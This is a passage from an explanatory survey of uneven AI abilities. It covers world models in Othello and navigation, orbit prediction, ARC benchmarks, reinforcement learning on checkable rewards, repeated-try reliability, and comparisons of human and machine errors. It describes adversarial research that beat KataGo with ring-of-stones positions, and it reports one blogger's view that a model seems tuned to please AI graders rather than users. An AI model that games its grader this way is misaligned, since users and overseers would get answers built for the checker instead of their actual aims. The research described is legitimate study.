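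That picture is the study's best-known result, but it came from the model trained on random walks, which coped well with detours. Even when the researchers replaced three quarters of its turns at random, 74% of its trips were valid. An impossible map therefore doesn't reliably predict how badly a model will navigate. The same-state test is also very strict. Two histories that lead to the same state fail as a pair if the model allows even one continuation after one but not the other, so a model whose map is mostly right could score 0.50. The evidence of a faulty map is much stronger for the two models trained on shortest routes, because both tests and the detours support it.

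Vafa and colleagues also retested two versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games did well on the new tests and played almost perfectly after forced detours. The version trained on championship games failed both tests and made mistakes as soon as it was forced into a detour, even though the two had scored similarly on the older checks. Good players avoid most of the positions that random play reaches. In both Othello and Manhattan, models trained on random behaviour recovered more of the structure than models trained on sensible behaviour.

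### Ellipses without gravity

Someone who has learned a rule can usually apply it to a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test whether a network can do the same, using a method they call an inductive bias probe. They train a finished network a little further on a small new task, then look at its answers to cases the new examples don't cover. Many different answers would be consistent with the few examples, so the ones the network gives show which cases it treats as similar.

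They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G × m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 other systems and used a program to search for a short formula that fitted its outputs. The program found a different formula for each of five sets of systems. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and ignored distance altogether. A comparison network that received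 the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The comparison may have been somewhat unfair. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. Positions alone therefore contain very little information about that mass, but the force depends on the mass, and the comparison network received it. This could explain some of the nonsense in the formulas. The explanation is less convincing for our own solar system, where a few true forces per planet should be enough to set the scale.

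*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to the way the network received its data. The original experiment divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring bins were no more related than any other two, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. When Liu's group plotted a circular orbit as the network represented it, they got four fuzzy clouds. The network couldn't apply a law that depends on distance without measuring distance accurately.

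They therefore trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, adding noise to past positions so that the networks learned to tolerate small errors. These networks predicted orbits well but still didn't use Newton's law. Given 100 past positions, they encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998 (where 1 is perfect), but encoded the force less clearly, with an R² of about 0.9. Johannes Kepler had described orbits as ellipses in the 17th century, decades before Newton explained them.

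When Liu's group let the network see only two positions, the pattern reversed. The force was now readable at 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. This makes sense, because Newton's law needs only two positions to predict a third:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − Δt² × GM × current/r³

Here Δt is the time between observations and GM is the strength of the sun's gravity. Suppose a planet moves on a circle of radius 1, with GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, and that it was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity subtracts 0.04 from the first coordinate, giving (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places. Two points don't show the whole curve, so a network given only those points must compute something close to the gravitational pull.

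Liu and colleagues chose the limit to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. They describe it as a simple, general assumption. It is simple, but a scientist with unexplained data wouldn't know how much history to hide. Their evidence comes from readouts, without an intervention like the one on Othello-GPT. Their simulation was also easier, with one planet at a time and the same sun throughout.

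The networks with the longer context predicted more accurately, so gradient descent did not favor Newton's account. An ellipse is also a real regularity, so it would be unfair to call it a trick. Several rules can generate the same data, and only some of them help with a new task, so one has to specify the rule before judging whether a network has learned it.

The same is true of Othello. Vafa and colleagues gave boards arbitrary labels, trained networks on a few of those labels, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to two move lists that led to the same board. A transformer previously trained on Othello did no better than one without that training. Yet when they trained an Othello network to reconstruct the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. Across all the network designs they tried, boards with the same legal moves received more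 similar labels than boards with different ones.

Training a network to predict the next token in random games reinforces whatever helps it predict legal moves. The network can therefore form an internal representation of the board and use it to predict moves, as the intervention on Othello-GPT demonstrated, but still not rely on it when the task changes. The tests disagree because some measure what information the network's activity contains, some measure what it uses for its original task, and some measure what it carries over to a new one.

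### Rings of stones

A Go program can be stronger than any human and still have gaps in what it has learned. Players place stones on a grid, and a connected group of stones is captured when it has no empty points next to it. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, learned mainly by playing against itself. Starting in 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacker.

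The attacker's most effective method was to let KataGo form a ring of stones around a small group, and then surround the ring. KataGo behaved as if the ring were safe until the ring could no longer be saved. People could learn the method too. Playing without a computer's help, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the research team, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program. Some other leading Go programs had the same weakness.

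Such rings are rare in normal play, so training gave the program little practice at judging them. One suggestion is that the network assesses a group by passing information from each stone to the next, which works for most shapes but could count the same empty points repeatedly on a ring. Nobody has established that this is the cause.

Retraining helped only partly. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained a new attacker against each. KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training, which protected it against the original attack, but the new attacker won 91% of its games. A version trained through several rounds of attack and repair lost 81%. A vision transformer, which processes the board differently from KataGo's usual network, lost 78%. Most of the reliable new attacks still used rings. The extra training evidently prepared KataGo better for the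 rings it included than for rings in general, although these results don't show how well KataGo's current networks would do.

### A new rule from three examples

All these systems had millions of examples of a single rule. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, tests whether a system can learn a new rule from a few examples. *MADIL* (2025), which describes a program for solving ARC tasks, reports that a task has 3.3 examples on average and usually one test grid. Each example pairs an input grid with an output grid. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30, with ten possible colours. The solver has to produce the output for the test grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

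In one task, each input is a three-by-three grid with one grey cell in each row. The output fills each row with a single colour that depends on whether its grey cell was on the left, in the middle or on the right. The solver has to infer this rule from the examples.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has released two harder versions. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but makes the rules more complicated. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out what each action does and what the goal is, and the score also depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

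| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winner of the first public contest | about 20% |
| | December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Best models at launch | below 5% |
| | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
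| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, or 99.9% with OpenAI's features |

The ARC-AGI-1 scores come from different sets of hidden tasks, so small differences between them mean little. Scores have clearly risen overall, and on ARC-AGI-3 the rise took six months.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes what had gone wrong in the first of those months. The foundation had studied 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models often identified what single actions did but didn't combine them into a plan. By the sixth step of one game, Claude had written in its reasoning that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring.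 The models also mistook new games for famous ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as a version of *Breakout*, an arcade game with a paddle and bricks. This resembles the altered riddles, where familiar wording led to the wrong solution.

GPT-6 Astra's two scores, both published on 3 September, differ because the model was tested with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each game's state to a model and the model's chosen actions back to the game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed to manage the material available to the model during a long game. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models.

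The lower number is the fairer comparison with Claude Opus 5, and the higher one shows what the complete system can do. The higher number also suggests that many of the failures on the Standard harness came more from losing track of what had already happened than from failing to discover the rules. By either number, claims from early 2026 that such games were beyond language models no longer hold.

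### Correct grids, unintended rules

A correct grid doesn't prove that the solver found the intended rule. Suppose that in every example of a task, only the largest shape remains in the output, and that shape also happens to have the highest colour number. "Keep the largest shape" and "keep the highest number" both fit the examples, and they may also give the same answer on the test grid.

Melanie Mitchell, who wrote the Yale Review essay on jagged intelligence, has studied this problem with her group at the Santa Fe Institute. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) wrote simpler ARC-style tasks built around basic concepts. In *Do AI models perform human-like abstract reasoning across modalities?* (2025), the group had newer models solve those tasks and state the rule in words. When the grids came as text, the best models produced about as many correct grids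 as people did, but their stated rules relied on superficial patterns more often than people's did. When the grids came as images, the models often stated the right rule and then failed to apply it. Grid scores alone would therefore overrate the models' grasp of the rules on text and underrate it on images. However, a model's stated rule may not be the one it used. Claude's explanation of how it added numbers, for example, didn't match the method it had used.

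*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) avoids that difficulty by having models use the rule in five ways, each of which a program can check. The model has to write code that carries out the rule, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, invent a pair of its own, repair a faulty pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Each task starts in a new conversation that includes the original examples.

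Five models attempted the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct grid 84% to 89% of the time, but Gemini passed all five checks on only 58% of tasks, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude on 38%. The ranking of the models also changed. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on ordinary grids, 63%, but passed all five checks on 39% of tasks, about the same as Claude. MiniMax M2.5 got 73% of the grids right but passed all five checks on only 21% of tasks.

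Much of the drop comes from requiring the model to pass five checks instead of one. A model that passes each check 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time if its failures are independent. To test whether using different checks matters, Beger and colleagues took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. Running the five different checks once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and running one check five times did so in 20.2%. Most of this modest difference comes from the check in which the model invents a pair. Without that check, the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%.

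The paper claims that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly. When a model had written a working program but gave a wrong answer on another check, the program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time. A low figure is expected, because a correct program should disagree with a wrong answer. The figure does rule out the possibility that most of the mistakes came from consistently applying another rule that also fits the examples. It doesn't show that a model contradicted a rule it had in view, because the model wrote the program in a separate conversation and may have inferred a different rule each time.

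The group also wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC, that no model could have trained on. The models passed all five checks on only 1% to 8% of them. They did worst at writing the program, succeeding 6% to 25% of the time. These results are harder to dismiss, but the researchers did not measure how often people pass all five checks. They kept a task if at least one of two or three colleagues could produce the correct grid. They also ran most models at low reasoning effort to save money, so the models could probably have done better.

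Any test of this kind can also count a pair as wrong when it follows another reasonable rule, because three examples never determine a rule completely. In the task with the grey cells, one published program extends the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. This extension fits every example, but a solver would have little reason to guess it. Only about 3% of the models' programs passed when the researchers tested them on examples from such broader versions of the tasks.

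Success on a task also varied between runs. GPT-5.4 passed all five checks on 185 of the 400 public tasks in one run and on 188 in another, but it did so in both runs on only 146.

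## Reinforcement learning and consistency across repeated tries

GPT-5.4 could pass all five checks on a grid puzzle in one run and fail them in the next because a language model normally generates text partly at random. The network outputs a score for every possible next token, and the software running it turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities.

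### At least once, or every time

If zᵢ is the network's score for token i, the probability of drawing that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with scores 2 and 0. The higher-scoring token has a probability of 88% at T = 1, 98% at T = 0.5 and 73% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. At normal temperatures, one unusual token early in a chain of thought can send the rest of the calculation in another direction.

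Even at a temperature of zero, a model's answers to the same question can vary. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models were asked the same questions repeatedly at this setting, their answers differed in correctness 0.2% to 4.9% of the time. This is probably because the hardware doesn't always add numbers in the same order, so tiny rounding differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

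Researchers use two measures for repeated tries. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are right. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI used pass@k in 2021 to evaluate models that write programs, where a user can run several versions and keep one that works. Shunyu Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k in 2024 for customer-service agents, which have to handle every customer correctly. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

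pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

A test score averages a model's success rate over many questions, so two models with the same accuracy can be very different to use. An erratic model might get each question right 80% of the time, while a consistent model always gets the same 80% of questions right and never gets the others. Over four tries, the erratic model has a 99.8% chance of answering a question correctly at least once (pass@4) and a 41% chance of answering it correctly every time (pass^4). The consistent model scores 80% on both measures.

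Real models differ in this way too. Faghih's group gave models several equivalent wordings of each question in MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same average accuracy, within 0.1 percentage points. But Llama 3 8B got all five wordings of a question right 10.0 points more often, and at least one of the five right 9.3 points less often.

### Rewarding the answers that check out

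Reinforcement learning on checkable answers depends on this randomness. The training program gives the model a problem and samples a group of answers, perhaps eight, each with its own chain of thought. A checker compares the final answers with the known solution, or runs the programs the model wrote, and gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The training program then computes an advantage for each answer:

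advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.25. Gradient descent raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in answers with a negative advantage. DeepSeek's widely copied version, GRPO, also divides the advantages by the spread of the rewards and limits how far one update can move the model.

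We can follow the effect in a model with only two ways to solve a problem, one of which works. Let z be the difference between their scores at T = 1, so the working method has probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). On average, an update with learning rate η changes z by

η × p × (1 − p)

With η = 1, one update raises how often the model uses a method from 25% to 28.7% of the time, but from 1% to only 1.01%. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups of eight contain only wrong answers.

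A model also learns nothing from a group when all eight answers are right, which happens in 78% of groups if the model is right 97% of the time. Training therefore removes common mistakes quickly and rare ones slowly, unless developers search for the problems where mistakes remain.

Because the reward depends only on the final answer, nobody has to write out or grade the steps. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that this kind of training, without any worked demonstrations first, raised a model's single-try accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. But a chain of thought that reaches the right answer by luck gets the same reward as a sound one.

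### Better odds or new ability

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model already produces sometimes, so it might make existing abilities more dependable without adding any. Yang Yue and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing models before and after training, giving them up to hundreds of tries at each problem. The trained models did better on a single try, but with enough tries the original models caught up and often solved more of the problems.

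Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 20% of the time. After training, it always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. Its single-try accuracy has risen from 20% to 80%, but its pass@100, the share of problems it solves at least once in 100 tries, has fallen from nearly 100% to 80%, because training has suppressed the methods that occasionally solved the last two.

The same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, gained about 21 percentage points on a set of problems when its rewards were random, compared with 29 when they were correct. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model already had. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards, so Qwen's gain may be due to a peculiarity of its earlier training.

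One objection to the view that training adds nothing is that a high pass@k can come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue's group inspected some of the chains of thought and found valid solutions among them, so guessing doesn't explain all the correct answers. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted only answers that a language model judged to have sound reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems however many tries they allowed.

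The other objection is that most experiments stop training too early. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of tasks. It learned to solve some kinds of puzzles that the original model had failed every time.

On balance, short training seems mostly to make a model more likely to use methods it already has, while longer training on varied tasks can build some new ones. These experiments mostly used open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose developers rarely release the versions from before reinforcement learning. The distinction matters less to users than to theorists, because someone who can't check the answers can't use a model that is right once in 256 tries.

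### What a program can mark

Karpathy attributes much of the jaggedness of language models to this method. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he argued in April 2026 that mathematics and programming had advanced fastest because a program can check the results. Writing and consulting have no such check. He had written in an earlier essay, "The more a task/job is verifiable, the more amenable it is to automation".

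The mechanism is sound, but his comparison did not isolate its effect. He compared people who had tried ChatGPT's free voice mode with professionals using the most expensive coding models, so the two groups differed in their models as well as their tasks. Progress is also easier to measure where answers can be checked, so measurements may have missed some improvement in writing.

Comparing tasks within one model is more informative. Faghih and colleagues tested Qwen3, a family of open models from 2025, on MMLU questions, which test knowledge more than calculation. Switching on the models' reasoning mode lowered average accuracy by 3.0 points and the share of questions they got right in every wording by 10.9 points. Long reasoning evidently doesn't help on every task, though a model with its reasoning mode switched off has still been trained to reason.

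In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi made a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. He wrote that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one user's opinion, but one would expect such a failure from training on rewards, because the update rule depends on the checker's verdict, not the user's intention.

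But verifiability can't be the whole explanation. A program can easily check a model's answer about the time on a clock or the number of r's in a word, yet models failed at both tasks long after they had become good at competition mathematics. A checkable answer makes this kind of training possible, but developers still have to collect such questions and choose to train on them. The model also has to answer correctly some of the time during training. If its image encoder doesn't preserve information about the gap between two lines, rewarding correct answers can't restore that information unless training also changes the encoder.

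### Alice's brother

A model can also solve one version of a problem very reliably and fail almost every time on another. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) used this question: Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister.

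The researchers made four variations of the problem by changing only N and M, which were never larger than 7. They gave GPT-4 each variation 60 times with each type of prompt. It was almost never right on one variation and almost always right on another, whether the prompt asked it to think carefully or to give only the answer. With 60 tries, chance could move a score by about 13 percentage points at most, so random sampling can't explain the difference. Any ambiguity about whether all the children have the same parents would apply equally to every variation, so it can't explain the difference either.

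The researchers used control questions to rule out other simple explanations. They kept the opening but asked instead how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The last question has the same answer as the original and requires the same sum. Models solved the controls without large fluctuations, so they could read the numbers, add them and recognise that Alice is a girl. They had trouble combining these steps from the brother's point of view.

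Reasoning models, including o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, did better on average, but their results also fluctuated strongly. That fits the idea that reasoning training can raise accuracy without teaching a method that works for every case. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier. Newer models may have been trained on the question, as with the kiwi problem. Nezhurina and colleagues found that such training raised Llama 3.1 8B from zero to strong performance.

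Rewording a problem can affect whether a model solves it, as can changing the numbers. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording and an average of 89.7% across equivalent wordings. Across 13 models, average scores usually moved by no more than 5 points, but in the worst case 23% of the questions switched between right and wrong. Some of these changes may come from faulty rewordings, since human checkers agreed with the automatic judgement of equivalence in 92% to 98% of cases.

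The group's other study separated the effect of wording from that of random sampling. Two answers from Qwen3 8B to the same factual question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time when the wording was identical and 17.2% of the time when it changed. Wording had the larger effect in 11 of 12 such comparisons. Testing a model by repeating one wording therefore makes it look more dependable than it will be for users who phrase the question in their own ways.

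### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released on 24 November 2026, combines repeated tries with variations. Its 544 elementary prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. In one prompt, the model sees a group of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

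Kelly and colleagues started from simple failures that people had shared on social media, sorted the abilities involved into 23 types, and wrote new questions for each. They kept 321 seed questions that were easy to explain, required no expertise and would make a failure look absurd. The final test covers 20 of the 23 types. They published 112 of the prompts and kept 432 private so that developers can't train on them.

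A family counts toward the main score, family pass^4, only if the model answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. A more generous score, family pass@4, counts a family if the model solves it at least once. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries and had a family pass@4 of 100%, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%.

Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, gives results for some individual models:

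| | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 73.7% |
| Weakest of the 18 models | 18.6% |

With only 136 families, chance could move Astra's score by four or five points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little. Even the weakest model solved 98.5% or more of the families at least once.

The averages also show that the errors are not spread evenly. If a model were right on 97% of tries and every try were independent, it would get all 16 right with probability 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The leading models did much better than that. Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries, so it would have completed about 70% of families if its tries were independent, but it completed 92.4%. Its failures must therefore cluster on particular prompts or families, while it gets most of the others right almost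 every time.

Two quite different patterns of errors would produce nearly the same scores as those of the leading models. In the first, a model is perfect on six families out of seven and right 80% of the time on every prompt in the seventh. In the second, it is perfect except on one prompt in every seventh family, which it gets right only 16% of the time. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would largely fix the scattered mistakes in the first pattern, but would usually return the wrong answer to the difficult prompts in the second.

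Clustering offers less protection when a job has many different steps, because mistakes accumulate, as they did in the Tower of Hanoi. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks. If each step were drawn independently from questions like these, a model with 97% accuracy per step would fail more than half the time once a task reached 23 steps. But an agent's steps may be easier than questions chosen for their difficulty, and an agent can sometimes notice and correct a mistake.

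Failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Most of these were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). Even allowing for the fact that 316 of the 544 prompts contain images, a prompt with an image was at least about twice as likely to produce a wrong answer as a text-only prompt.

Extra reasoning helped much less with these failures than it did with text and symbols, which fits GPT-5.5's results on ActiveVision. A model can recheck a sum in its chain of thought, but it can't find a mug it missed in a picture by rereading its own description.

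The scores are a limited guide to everyday use because of how Kelly's group chose the questions. A seed qualified only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four tries. The test is therefore harder than a random set of simple questions would be. But the rule also let in questions that models seldom fail. If all five models answer a question correctly 97% of the time, there is still a 46% chance that it will qualify through at least one error in the 20 tries. Such questions will tend to look easier on a second test, which may account for a small part of the progress Google reports over the past six months.

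A language model also graded the answers, and a score that requires 16 correct answers in a row is sensitive to grading mistakes. If the grader wrongly rejected one correct answer in 200, independently each time, a perfect model would lose about 8% of the families, roughly as many as Astra lost. The real effect is probably smaller, because a list of five colours is easy to grade.

People wouldn't necessarily get a perfect score either. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models, even though at least three of four raters had to get each seed right for it to be included. He gives no human result for 16 answers in a row, so the test doesn't show that people are more consistent than the best models.

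## How machine errors compare with human errors

People scored lower than the leading models on Humanity's First Exam, so a system can surprise its users with simple mistakes and still make fewer of them than they would. But we can learn little from error rates about how alike people and machines are. It helps to ask separately whether machines err as often as people, whether they err on the same items, and whether they make the same mistakes on those items.

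### Measuring shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of whether two observers err on the same items, which they called error consistency. The observers, human or machine, classify the same images. They agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, even if their wrong answers differ. Two accurate observers will agree on most images by chance, so the measure corrects for the agreement one would expect if their errors were unrelated:

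κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Suppose one observer classifies 90 of 100 images correctly and the other 80. Their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and κ depends on how many errors they share:

| Shared errors | Both right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
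| 0 | 70 | 0.70 | −0.15 |
| 2 | 72 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 5 | 75 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

κ for these two observers can't exceed 0.62, because the first made only ten errors. It can reach 1 only if both observers are equally accurate. If one observer makes no errors, κ is zero whatever the other does, so the measure is of little use for a model that is almost always right.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more intuitive meaning. If two observers are equally accurate, a κ of 0.3 is the expected result when the second copies 30% of the first one's responses and gives the rest independently. The paper also shows that κ is noisy. In the example above, one more shared error raises it by 0.08. Even with 400 images, the margin of error spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap researchers had reported between people and machines.

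### Sketches, silhouettes and noise

The 2020 study used the images with conflicting shapes and textures, such as the cat with elephant skin. Error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people, but only 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. The networks' errors were much more alike, with a consistency of 0.711 between ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, which its designers had modelled on the primate visual system.

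Unequal accuracy may explain part of the gap. On these images the shape counts as the right answer, but ResNet-50 mostly followed texture. If a person is right 80% of the time and a network 20%, κ can't exceed about 0.12, so a value of 0.068 would be more than half the maximum.

This objection is weaker against the larger follow-up, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues' *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). Ninety people and 52 models classified 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The best models matched or beat human accuracy on most sets. On the 12 sets where model accuracy exceeded human accuracy, the models tended to misclassify different images than people did, and the more accurate models' errors were no more like people's. On the other five, which included sketches and silhouettes, error consistency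 rose with accuracy, and models trained on far more data made errors more like people's.

The researchers suggest that networks resemble each other because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. If so, two very different networks trained on the same images should agree more than two identical networks trained on different images. Their tests supported this prediction.

Newer models have removed some of the differences. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested image generators as classifiers. The researchers added noise to a picture, had the generator restore it once for each possible label, and chose the label whose restored picture was closest to the original. Google's Imagen followed shape in 99% of the conflicts, slightly more often than people do. Its error consistency with people across the 17 sets was 0.31, compared with 0.28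 for CLIP, 0.26 for ViT-22B and 0.21 for ResNet-50. People still agreed with each other considerably more, so sharing the human preference for shape was evidently not enough to produce human errors.

The ranking of these models may not mean much. Klein and colleagues reanalysed the earlier comparisons with proper margins of error and found that many differences between models were too small to distinguish from chance, although the gap between people and machines remained.

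κ ignores which wrong answer an observer gives. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) therefore also measured how often two observers who are both wrong choose the same wrong label. They grouped the alterations by how much each one lowered human accuracy, so that a mild blur could be compared fairly with mild noise. With mild alterations, several models came close to the level of agreement between people on wrong labels, although they still erred on different images. A slightly degraded picture often suggests one particular wrong object, and it can suggest that object to a person and a network alike.

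Models that learn from both images and text, such as CLIP, were the most consistently human-like, but none agreed with people as closely as people agree with each other. The study didn't include the leading chatbots. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares people's descriptions of scenes with those of models, including recent multimodal language models. The only type of error that remained significant in these recent models was relying on different parts of the image than people do, which was also the type that changed the descriptions least. Describing a scene demands less careful looking than tracing a rope, so this result is compatible with the very low scores on ActiveVision.

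### Is what people find hard also hard for models?

People who have watched a model solve a difficult problem usually trust it with an easier one. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Lexin Zhou and colleagues examined whether this is safe. They tested models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography and science questions, and tasks such as reformatting information. They estimated how hard people would find each item, for instance by counting the carries in a sum.

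The models failed more often on items that people would find harder, but users could not count on a right answer at any level of difficulty, however low. The larger models had improved mainly on hard items. They also declined fewer questions than their predecessors and often gave plausible wrong answers instead. People who were checking the answers frequently accepted the wrong ones. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the error rates are out of date.

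*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, November 2026) compares people with two open reasoning models on the ARC grid puzzles. The models were Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, the second at three levels of reasoning effort. Across 400 tasks, the rank correlation between human and model success rates was between 0.30 and 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order of difficulty and 0 no relationship. Success rates under the different model settings correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.49 to 0.82.

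That upper figure is less impressive than it looks, because three of the four settings are the same model. The human success rates are also rough estimates, since each person tried only a few tasks, and this would weaken any correlation with them. The correlation was about as low for a setting that solved 25% of the tasks as for one that solved 81%, so a ceiling effect doesn't explain it. On these puzzles, how hard people find a task predicts whether a model will fail it, but only weakly. Human difficulty may have seemed a better guide in Zhou's study partly because the items there ranged from trivial sums to very long ones.

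### Turning wrong grids into programs

People and models may still make similar mistakes on the tasks that both get wrong. To find out, LeGris and colleagues tried to recover the rule behind each wrong grid. Each of the 400 tasks has a reference program that carries out the correct rule, written by a person in a small language of 160 functions. For each wrong grid, they asked one of Google's Gemini models to edit the program to produce that grid instead. They sampled 15 sets of edits per error, with a limit of two, four or eight changed lines, ran each edited program, and kept the ones that reproduced the error. On larger grids, they allowed up to two cells to differ.

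In one task, every shape should turn blue except the least common one, which should turn red. The most frequent human error matches a program that turns the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third.

After the researchers removed probable mouse slips and plain copies of the input, the method reproduced 52.5% of the remaining human errors on these tasks and 51.5% to 62.8% of those from each model setting. The other errors may follow more complicated rules, or no rule at all.

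In the reproduced errors, both people and models tended to use a simpler rule than the correct one. The programs that reproduced human errors were 19.1% shorter than the reference programs, while the same editing procedure shortened programs by only 5.2% when the target was the correct grid. Both also used rules that fit only some of the examples, which accounted for about a fifth of the reproduced human errors and 20% to 40% of those by the weakest and strongest model settings. The most common error for both was choosing the wrong property, such as a shape's position instead of how often it occurs.

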